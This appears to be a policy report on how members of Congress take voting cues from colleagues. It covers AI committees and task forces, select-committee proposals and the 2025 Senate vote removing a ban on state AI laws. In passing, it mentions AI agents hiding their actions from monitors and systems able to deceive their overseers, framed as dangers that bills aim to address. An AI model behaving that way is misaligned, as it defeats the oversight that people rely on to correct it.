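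All these bills helped veterans, a cause both parties support. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on something as prominent as President Obama's health law. His experiments are good evidence that one legislator's knowledge can affect another's position, but his percentages may not apply to Congress or to AI.

### Who gives cues in the Senate

Senators call out their votes to a clerk, so those who vote later can find out how others voted. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues used C-SPAN recordings to time every senator's vote on 16 amendments in 2003 and 2004. They expected senators who give cues to vote early and those who take cues to wait.

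Committee chairs and ranking members tended to vote early. At any given moment, those who had not yet voted were about a third more likely to do so than other senators who had not voted, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Each additional term in office raised the likelihood of voting by about 6 percent.

Overall, party leaders did not vote early. They voted earlier than others on the eight most debated amendments, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the amount of debate made the difference. Ordinary members of the committee responsible for a bill didn't vote early either. On the less debated amendments, cosponsors and senators with more extreme ideologies voted early.

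Voting order is only indirect evidence of influence. A senator may vote early because she was already in the chamber or has a plane to catch, and others may not have followed her. The researchers accounted for how busy senators were and how far away their offices were, but they didn't study whether later voters copied earlier ones. Their findings suggest whom senators might follow, but Fong's findings are better evidence that members follow anyone at all.

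The researchers also allow for cues that work in reverse, as when a Democrat votes no because a Republican voted yes. Fong finds this implausible in Congress. Many measures pass or fail by large margins, so an opponent's vote is often a poor reason to vote the other way. Members of both parties also care whether a bill is well made. His objection is weakest for a bill closely tied to one person. A Republican may oppose the superintelligence ban knowing only that Bernie Sanders wrote it.

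### Whose view prevails: an illustration with four members

Fong's calculation assumes that a member who takes a cue doesn't pass it on. If she does, an opinion can reach people who have never met the expert. A simple model named after the statistician Morris DeGroot shows how this could happen. The members and numbers below are invented.

Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee are deciding how to vote on an off-switch bill. Each has a view from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for) and will vote yes if it is above 50. Ann knows the most about AI and starts at 90. Ben starts at 50, Cal at 40 and Dee at 0.

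They talk once a week, and after each talk everyone's new view is a weighted average of the old ones. Ben, Cal and Dee each give their own view a weight of 70 percent and Ann's 30 percent. Ann gives her own view 70 percent and each of the others 10 percent. So after the first week Ben moves from 50 to (0.7 × 50) + (0.3 × 90) = 62.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
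| Ann | 90 | 72 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 62 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 60 |
| Cal | 40 | 55 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Dee | 0 | 27 | 41 | 48 | 52 | 60 |

Only Ann would have voted yes at the start, but by the fourth week all four would. Their starting views averaged 45, so the group would have ended up against the bill if it had given everyone equal weight. It ended at 60 because Ann's starting view counted for half of the result and each of the others' for a sixth: (90 ÷ 2) + (50 ÷ 6) + (40 ÷ 6) + (0 ÷ 6) = 60.

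These shares depend on how much weight members give each other's views. A member's share is the sum of everyone's shares, each multiplied by the weight that person gives her view. For Ann, this is (½ × 0.7) + 3 × (⅙ × 0.3) = ½. If Ben, Cal and Dee trusted her less and gave her view a weight of only 10 percent, all four members would have equal shares. They would then all settle at 45 and vote no, even though Ann would know as much about AI as before.

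Stubbornness can matter more than knowledge. If Dee never changed her mind under the first set of weights, the others would still vote yes after four weeks, but they would all vote no after eight and eventually reach her view of 0. Dee would win because Ann keeps listening to her a little but never influences her.

If Ann stopped listening to Dee and gave that 10 percent to her own view instead, Ann, Ben and Cal would settle at 72, while Dee stayed at 0. Similarly, two parties whose members listen only to their own side can each become united without coming any closer to the other.

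Real members don't average their views so neatly, and new events keep changing those views. The model also assumes that people influence each other, so it can't be evidence that they do. It does show why counting the members who are worried about AI isn't enough to predict a vote, since the result also depends on who trusts those members and how much time is left before the vote.

### Does AI risk suit cue-taking?

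In some ways AI risk is the kind of subject Matthews and Stimson had in mind. It is new and complex, and few members know much about it. Concern about losing control of AI also doesn't yet closely follow party lines. A member who has to judge whether a company could shut down a rogue system has good reason to ask one of the few colleagues who have learned about AI through committee or task force work.

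AI has become much more prominent since the summer of 2026. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues distinguish cue-taking on the floor from what happens on high-profile votes, such as those on the North American Free Trade Agreement and the 2010 health law. Members take public positions on these votes months in advance. They put more effort into such issues because mistakes would hurt them more, and their aides have time to do research. A vote on the superintelligence ban would probably be high-profile, and many members would decide early, under pressure from voters, donors and the president.

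Members who decide before a floor vote could still be following colleagues. A senator who announces her position in February may have consulted a colleague in January. Researchers who look at the timing of floor votes would miss this influence, as would anyone who assumes that a member's public statement reflects her own study of the subject.

Growing partisanship can make some colleagues less influential and others more so. If Trump attacks a safety bill and Republicans support him, most will know how their party wants them to vote without a colleague telling them. A Republican expert who agreed with the party would then have little influence, but one who broke with it could have a great deal, because colleagues would learn something new from his vote. By Fong's reasoning, a Democrat whom Republicans trust could also influence them, though there may be few such Democrats now that connections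 across the parties are so rare.

Fong also found a sign that knowledge slightly weakens party loyalty. After members joined a committee, their agreement on its bills with party colleagues they weren't connected to fell by about one percentage point, relative to the change in their agreement with members of the other party. Fong thinks members who understand a subject sometimes discover reasons to vote against their party. The effect may be even smaller on a bill the president cares about.

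Members will probably rely on cues most when they vote on a bill's details. A senator may have announced months ago that she supports an off switch, yet have no idea whether the law should cover models that a company uses only internally. An amendment on that question could decide whether the law applies to another Hugging Face breach. Few voters will have written to her about it, and the president may have said nothing. With a few minutes left to vote, she is likely to ask someone she trusts.

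## Committees and task forces that turn members into experts on AI

A senator can only ask a trusted colleague about an AI amendment if that colleague has had time to learn the subject. Members usually get that time by sitting on a committee, where they question witnesses, work with aides who follow one subject all year, and often help write the bill, so they know what its sponsors conceded to get it passed. Other members can see whom to ask from the committee's membership list. Fong's work on committee appointments suggests that members follow these experts, at least when they already have a connection to them.

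Congress has no committee dedicated to AI. Since 2023 its leaders have relied on temporary groups, which have taught some members a lot about the subject but produced very little law.

### The Senate forums of 2023

Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, formed a working group on AI with Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. They spent almost a year talking to technology companies and other experts, and invited every senator to a series of forums, according to ABC News' *Senators urge $32 billion in emergency spending on AI*.

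The eighth forum, on 6 December 2023, was about AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". The guests included Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both warn that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, and Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, also attended. They consider talk of extinction overblown and worry that rules based on it would hold back useful technology. Senators who came could hear this disagreement, which was largely missing from Bernie Sanders's events in 2026.

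It is hard to tell what senators thought of what they heard, because the forums were closed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) point out in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They object that technology executives had extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could check the executives' claims. Closed meetings may let senators ask basic questions without embarrassment. But senators who missed a forum couldn't read the discussion afterwards, and neither could their aides, so fewer people learned from it.

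The working group published its road map in May 2024. It recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, setting new testing standards, and requiring companies to be more open about their AI products. The four senators said little about human extinction, but they asked committees to define AGI and work out how likely and dangerous it was.

The most probable reason is that they wanted a document both parties could support. They told reporters that they sometimes disagreed but thought consensus was imperative. Extinction was hard to agree on because the invited experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. Research funding was much easier to agree on, and Rounds could defend it by talking about cures for cancer and better weapons.

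The Senate AI Working Group left existing committees to write the bills and hoped they would keep seeking outside advice. Several AI bills then failed, including bills on deceptive election ads and high-risk systems. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations, while Hickok and Rotenberg think the closed meetings contributed because the press and public never learned why Congress needed to act. But a House group that published its findings at length did no better, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation.

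### The House task force of 2024

In February 2024, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries appointed 12 members from each party to a task force on AI, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. The task force published its 253-page report, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, on 17 December (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). That Congress ended 17 days later. According to Don Beyer, Congress had acted on only one of the specific recommendations by May 2026.

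The task force seems to have done better at producing members who knew the subject. In September 2026 ten House members asked the leaders of both parties to "urgently advance legislation" on AI, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* lists the signers. Six of the ten (Beyer, Obernolte, Lieu, Sara Jacobs, Valerie Foushee and Scott Franklin) had served on the task force, compared with about one in 18 House members overall.

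Some members would have signed anyway, because leaders tend to appoint members who are already interested. The best test would compare members who got a seat with similar members who asked for one and were turned down, but leaders have not published a list of applicants.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called for the House to make the task force permanent in *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force*. It argued that members and their aides had spent many hours learning the subject, and that losing that knowledge would be "a grave mistake". House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to bring the task force back, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*.

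In December 2025, Jeffries then set up a commission of only Democrats. Its chairs were Lieu, Foushee, Josh Gottheimer, and the ranking members of two House committees, Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey. Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) reported that Democrats from the old task force would have "key roles". The commission may have helped Democrats agree with each other, but it gave Republicans no new expert from their own party to follow.

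The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started in November 2026. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, leads it with Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills. Lau and colleagues report that the members also want to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions, using their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened. A caucus has no formal power over bills, but if another company loses track of its agents, these members may be able to brief colleagues days or weeks before a committee can hold a hearing.

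### Who will handle AI in 2027

A guide for congressional aides from the Future of Life Institute (2025), updated in May 2026, lists 15 committees with some jurisdiction over AI, eight in the Senate and seven in the House. The list leaves out the House Oversight Committee, which can investigate almost any company, and the Senate health, education and labor committee, which Sanders expects to lead.

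Committees tend to choose remedies they have the authority to oversee. According to the guide, House Foreign Affairs advanced a bill that would let the president require export licenses for dangerous AI systems, including ones that could deceive the people overseeing them. House Science advanced a bill on reporting AI incidents. The Senate's homeland security committee advanced one that would require developers to guard against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. A member can become an expert on any of these subjects without learning much about whether an off switch for AI would work.

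The table lists six members who have said what they plan to do. Other reports name Lofgren, Robert Garcia, Jamie Raskin and Sanders as likely chairs. Jim Himes and Elizabeth Warren are now the top Democrats on their committees, which usually puts a member first in line to be chair.

| Committee | Part of AI policy it covers | Likely chair | Stated plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Science | Technical standards and civilian research | Zoe Lofgren (Calif.) | Legislation on AI, quantum technology and fusion |
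| House Oversight | Investigations of government and companies | Robert Garcia (Calif.) | Investigate corporate practices, including misuse of personal data |
| House Judiciary | Courts, copyright, the Justice Department | Jamie Raskin (Md.) | Investigate corruption and companies' dealings with the administration |
| House Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Jim Himes (Conn.) | Find out how Nvidia's best chips reached China |
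| Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Work, health and schools | Bernie Sanders (Vt.) | Ban superintelligence |
| Senate Banking | Export controls | Elizabeth Warren (Mass.) | Pass laws for technology companies that she says can't police themselves |

Only Sanders's plan is mainly about losing control of AI, and his committee probably wouldn't handle his bill. Lofgren is better placed to write a law on testing. She announced her bid to chair the House Science Committee the day after the election, in the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). But most of her comments in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* were about the president's treatment of research agencies. She also thinks politics may make legislation harder to pass on AI than on quantum technology or fusion.

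The table omits some committees important to AI bills. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi is the top Democrat on House Homeland Security, where the AI Kill Switch Act has been pending since July. Pallone is the top Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, and Maria Cantwell of Washington is the top Democrat on Senate Commerce. Gary Peters and Dick Durbin, the top Democrats on the Senate's homeland security and judiciary committees, are retiring, so other senators will take their places.

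Party leaders still have some say over who gets these posts. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 groups asked the two leaders after the election to keep allies of the largest technology companies from chairing important committees. The groups wanted chairs who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws, and refuse money from the industry's super PACs.

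### The proposals for a single committee

Senator Ruben Gallego asked John Thune and Schumer on 9 September for a bipartisan select committee (one created for a single subject) that would start work in 2027. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request two weeks later, explaining that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). His committee would hold hearings, recommend policies and coordinate the Senate's work. He promised it would "complement, not displace" existing committees, but did not say who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover.

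John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, raised the idea again during November's contest for Senate leader. He withheld his endorsement and asked both candidates for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. Chris Van Hollen answered that "we need a joint committee", with members from both chambers. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was already working closely with the incoming heads of committees, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The proposal lost its most prominent supporter in the Senate when Van Hollen was defeated.

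In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress also calls for one panel with members from both chambers. Its main concern is AI systems that do the research needed to build better AI systems, a threat it considers urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint panel would give House and Senate negotiators the same evidence before they tried to agree on one text, but it would be harder to set up because both chambers would have to approve it.

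Lieu had privately pitched Democratic leaders on a select committee in the House. Most of the people Solender spoke to in September thought the idea had wide support and a decent chance of being created. Its opponents have since become more active. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the select committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

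These leaders have a selfish motive, but their argument is also reasonable. Their committees have experienced staff and can send a bill to the floor, while a new panel would need months to hire people. Ted Cruz, who will lose his chair in January anyway, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, who is about to lead Senate Finance, wanted to see the specifics first. Sanders, who is among the members of Congress most afraid of AI, did not immediately endorse the idea either.

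The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers were still undecided about a new Senate committee on AI. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee, and Schumer has not taken a position. The House may decide first because, according to the National Law Review, it normally sets up its committees through the rules package it adopts when a new Congress meets.

### What a special committee could and couldn't do

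The best argument for a special committee is that most members will never study AI closely, so they need a few colleagues who do. Without one, 15 committees would each have to find aides who understand how an AI agent might hide its actions from the people monitoring it. One senior Democrat told Solender that a select committee could "do that work for me." But if everyone else stops studying AI, nobody will be able to notice when the special committee gets something wrong.

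The most serious objection is that select committees usually can't write law. The one House Democrats created on climate change in 2019 could hold hearings and make recommendations but had no authority over bills. If a similar AI committee agreed on an off switch, Thompson's committee would still have to take up the bill. Luján's promise not to displace anyone makes his committee easier to create, but it also means the other chairs can ignore it more easily. Party leaders could let the new committee advance bills itself, but then the existing chairs would have much more to lose and would fight harder to stop it.

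#### Delay

The House task force took ten months to report, and a commission that includes outside experts could take longer. FedScoop's *Warner, Rounds float federal commission to guide AI policymaking* describes a bill by Rounds and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to create a commission on AI and work that would include ten members of Congress. The commission would have 13 months after enactment to deliver its final recommendations. Even if a new version became law on the first day of the next Congress, the deadline would fall in February 2028, during a presidential campaign.

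Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks a commission can work quickly in an emergency. Her examples are the commissions that reconsidered the government's role after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She also wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the commission's findings. Following her advice would avoid much of the delay, but a member who doesn't want to vote on an off switch could still say that Congress should wait for the experts.

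#### Who gets the seats

Critics of the House Democrats' commission think its leaders were too close to the industry from the start. Gottheimer is a former Microsoft executive who owns Microsoft stock worth millions, though he says an independent manager controls his portfolio. The Lever reviewed campaign records and found that the commission's five leaders had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors (reprinted in Truthout as *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*). Ron Conway, a technology investor and top backer of Leading the Future, gave Lofgren's committees $58,000 together with his wife. The Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, complained to Jeffries that Foushee had reportedly helped write an industry-friendly agenda for another group of Democrats.

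The commission's stated purpose gave them another reason for suspicion. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025) describes that purpose as developing expertise "in partnership with the innovation community". By September, amid the alarm over AI, Jeffries said the commission's task was to present an "aggressive framework". Still, donations are a poor guide to what these members will do. Lieu, one of the five, wrote the off-switch bill, and Foushee signed the September letter asking for urgent legislation.

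A committee could also attract too many members who are already convinced of the danger, because members who think the fears are silly have little reason to ask for a seat. The volunteers may then agree with each other long before they persuade anyone else. Democrats could make this worse by giving themselves most of the seats, as they will on ordinary House committees. An even split between the parties, like the task force's, would suit a bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate.

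Which Republicans serve may matter more than how many. Moran already supports an off switch, so colleagues would learn little from his vote. A respected Republican who had doubted the danger could win over more of them if he spent six months questioning engineers and then backed the bill. But he might still oppose the bill afterward, and the sponsors would have given their best-informed critic a public platform.

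## The votes on blocking state AI laws

The best test so far of how members vote on AI is the fight over preempting state AI laws, which began in a House committee in May 2025 and ended in the Senate about seven weeks later. Reporters documented who changed position, when, and for what stated reason.

### A ban inside a budget bill

On 11 May 2025, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released his committee's part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. It included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws (Hendrix, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, 2025). The committee approved the text three days later by 29 votes to 24. Democrats were united against it, and Republicans voted down Frank Pallone's amendment to remove the ban, according to Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans push for 10 year moratorium on state AI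 laws* (2025). Because the bill was a reconciliation bill, the ban would need only a simple majority in the Senate.

Republicans later exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties from the moratorium (IAPP, *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The full House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The bill also contained tax cuts and immigration measures, so the vote is almost no evidence of what members thought about AI.

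Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no. MeriTalk reported that she said at a hearing on 5 June, "I thought I was voting on taxes, energy, and border security". If she had voted no, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215 unless Republican leaders had found another vote.

Greene appears to be the only member who publicly admitted missing the ban. Others may have missed it too and kept quiet out of embarrassment. But the text had been public for 11 days, and a member who regrets an unpopular vote may find it convenient to say she didn't know what was in the bill.

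She objected because she supported states' rights and feared the technology. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* quotes her refusing to vote for "the development of Skynet and the rise of the machines". Few other opponents in Congress talked about AI in those terms.

### Why Republican senators objected

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised the idea of a ban on state AI laws at a hearing in May. Sam Altman of OpenAI told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). Microsoft and Meta made the ban a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters said a patchwork of state laws would help China catch up.

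Reconciliation bills have to be about money, so Cruz's version made the ban a condition for federal broadband grants. This let opponents warn that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband program, not just the $500 million the bill added for AI projects (Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025)). Some Republican senators now worried about the grants, while others thought their states already had good AI laws (Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025)).

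Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the first Republican senators to object to the ban. On 18 June she held a press briefing with Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, and the attorneys general of their two states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). The ban threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Nashville's country music industry had championed and which restricts AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent.

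Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* that 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers also opposed it. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter to Congress opposing the ban. They argued mainly that states should keep the power to protect their own residents.

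Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to lawmakers. One of them, Megan Garcia, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would give companies a license to sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability".

On Steve Bannon's conservative show, the activist Mike Davis asked viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolies. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes opponents who distrusted these companies because they believed social media had stifled conservative speech during the pandemic. A senator could therefore hear the same request from a governor, a grieving parent and Bannon's audience, each for a different reason.

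### From Sunday's deal to Tuesday's vote

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and exempted rules on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. She agreed partly because she thought Cruz would then be more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

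That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Critics said even an exempted law could still be blocked if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase to challenge the ELVIS Act. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office.

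Blackburn withdrew on Monday night. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, she said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole ban.

Cruz still hoped to save the ban. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican opponents after Blackburn walked away. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so three Republicans would have produced a 50–50 tie on the amendment to remove the ban, and a tied amendment fails unless the vice president votes for it. Four Republicans would have been enough to pass it. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels, which would make four with Blackburn. On either count,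 one senator could have changed the result.

Support then collapsed, and the vote was not close. The U.S. Senate's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), its official floor log, shows that Cruz spoke about AI at 4:04 a.m. and that voting on the amendment began five minutes later. The amendment passed 99 to 1. Cruz voted for it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

Tillis opposed Trump's whole bill, and *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* attributes his vote to a principle of rejecting every amendment. That explanation can't be quite right, because earlier that night he joined every other Republican in trying to clear the way for a tax amendment about teachers. Either way, his vote probably had little to do with AI.

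The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). House members therefore never had to vote on the ban by itself, except in committee.

### Colleagues, party or voters

Cue-taking best explains the timing. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise had momentum while Blackburn supported it. Support disappeared within hours of her withdrawal. Voters' views and the governors' arguments hadn't changed between Sunday and Monday night, but Blackburn, a Republican who knew the issue, had changed her position after lawyers found a flaw in the text.

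Senators who shared Blackburn's concerns about children and musicians could reasonably follow her without reading the clause about burdens on AI systems, because she had helped negotiate the exemptions and thought they wouldn't protect either group. As committee chair, Cruz was also an obvious person to follow, but he cared most about preventing a patchwork of state laws, so these senators had less reason to follow him.

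Much of the collapse in support for the ban may have had nothing to do with influence, though. The 47 Democrats and the four Republicans named by Transformer provided 51 votes, enough to remove the ban. The other 48 votes to remove it came from Republicans, including Cruz. Once they expected the ban to lose, they had little to gain by voting to keep it and giving a future opponent material for an ad. Some of these senators may have already agreed with Blackburn, and others may still have wanted the ban.

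Party pressure explains the House vote much better than the Senate one. House leaders put the ban in a bill that almost every Republican wanted to pass. Senate leaders and the White House also backed the ban at first, according to the Associated Press, but couldn't save it. Party loyalty was still strong that night. In the next roll-call vote, on wind and solar projects, senators split exactly along party lines, 47 to 53.

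Part of the explanation may be that Trump never publicly took a position. Cruz claimed that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump had said nothing specific in public about the ban. Davis said he had texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. Republicans could therefore reject a policy of Trump's advisers without openly defying him.

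Republican leaders also had a good reason to drop the ban on state AI laws. The Senate passed the bill that afternoon by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. A fight over the ban could have defeated the bill and its tax cuts, which mattered far more to the party. The vote to remove the ban is therefore consistent with strong party pressure, if the leaders cared more about passing the bill than about keeping the ban.

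Voter pressure helps explain who objected first. Blackburn had musicians and a popular state law to defend, and other Republicans had broadband grants to defend. But most of the visible pressure on senators came from organized groups and state officials, who may not have represented the average voter. A senator could also have opposed the ban because she believed in states' rights, even if nobody had called her. This would fit Matsusaka's finding that legislators often follow their ideology over their constituents' wishes.

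Because 99 senators were on the same side, researchers have almost no way to tell these explanations apart. In a close vote, they could have checked whether senators who often cosponsored Blackburn's bills were more likely to switch sides when she did, and compared them with senators from states that had AI laws or needed the grants.

### A vote for state laws

Transformer's editor argued a few days after the vote that it was a victory more for critics of technology companies than for AI safety. He credited AI safety groups with building the coalition but thought that a ban aimed only at state rules on extreme risks would have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports his view, since she accepted a five-year ban when she thought it spared laws protecting children and artists, even though it had no exemption for laws on catastrophic risk.

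His prediction is a guess about a vote that never took place. Some conservatives, including Greene, mentioned the dangers of more powerful AI, and governors who care about states' rights might have opposed a narrower ban too. But most opponents gave reasons that had little to do with people losing control of AI.

Some of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban still supported preemption. In the spring of 2026, Cruz called it an important priority of the president. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, also told Raw Story that some federal preemption was appropriate. "I'm normally a states' rights girl," she said, but she considered AI a matter of interstate commerce. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said preemption made sense in the long run, but only with strong federal guardrails. He and Lummis might vote differently on a bill that replaced state laws with a national standard, depending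 on how strict the standard was.

Someone who fears losing control of AI could also want the federal government to regulate it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thinks states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A developer in one state can release a system that does damage in all the others, so there is a good case for a national rule. The usual objection is that Congress hasn't written one, and that blocking state rules before it does would leave people with no protection.

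### New attempts at preemption

Supporters of the ban tried again within five months. In November 2025, technology lobbyists and the Trump administration were working to put it into the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. UnHerd (2025) listed opponents as varied as Bannon, Hawley, Paul and the governors of California, Florida and Arkansas. Many of them had also fought the first ban. The attempt failed, apparently without a recorded vote on preemption.

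On 11 December, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. It created the Justice Department task force and cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws. The same condition had hurt Cruz's proposal in the Senate, but the order did not need a Senate vote. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

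The threat may still influence state legislatures. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It isn't clear how much the lawsuits influenced the change.

In Congress, the proposals have become narrower since the first ban.

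| Proposal | What would happen to state laws | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | States could not enforce most AI laws for ten years | Senate removed the ban |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | A five-year ban with exemptions, tied to federal money | Cruz withdrew it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | A three-year block on state laws about AI development | Still only a draft |
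| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | States could not impose new duties on developers in three areas | Lapses on 3 January |
| Lori Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Laws more protective than the federal one would stand | Outline published, full text not released |

Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the June draft came from a bipartisan group in the House. The draft would have blocked state laws on developing AI, leaving states more room to regulate how people use it, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A time limit lets Congress correct a mistake, but Fiefia objected to a three-year block because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

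### The FRONTIER Act's ceiling and Trahan's floor

Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, which excludes all but the largest projects. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, set rules for companies that use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy.

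These exceptions would have answered many of the objections to the 2025 ban, since states could still protect children from chatbots. But the three areas where states could add no rules of their own are the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. If the federal audits were weak, a state worried about rogue AI could not require better ones.

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states set stricter rules than the federal law, but not weaker ones. For example, if the federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, Section 9(b) as introduced would stop a state from passing a new law that required a report within three days. Trahan's revision would allow that state law, but the federal law would override a state law that allowed 30 days.

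Other cases would be harder to judge. A state might require reports within three days but only for fatal incidents, while the federal law might cover many more incidents but set a later deadline. Without the bill's full text, it is unclear which law would count as more protective or who would decide.

Technology companies have less reason to support a floor, because they could still face different rules in each state. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA's chief economist estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says preemption isn't a goal in itself and that he wants one consistent national approach.

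Butler suggests that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less need to write their own rules, and companies would get much of the consistency they want. But companies would have to accept strict rules, and some might prefer the patchwork of state laws.

Trahan's revision came 16 days after Democrats won both chambers. It is better evidence of changed bargaining power than of changed beliefs about AI, because Democrats no longer needed Republican leaders to bring the bill to the House floor. Lau and colleagues reported that the revision would also require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

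Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December. Trahan could pass the bill in the House without him, but the bill would need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Cruz and Lummis want preemption, and a federal minimum that states could exceed would provide little of it. A stricter limit on state laws might win them over but lose Democrats who think states should be free to go further. Senators did not face that choice when they voted 99 to 1 on the 2025 ban, because it offered no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

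### This year's defense bill

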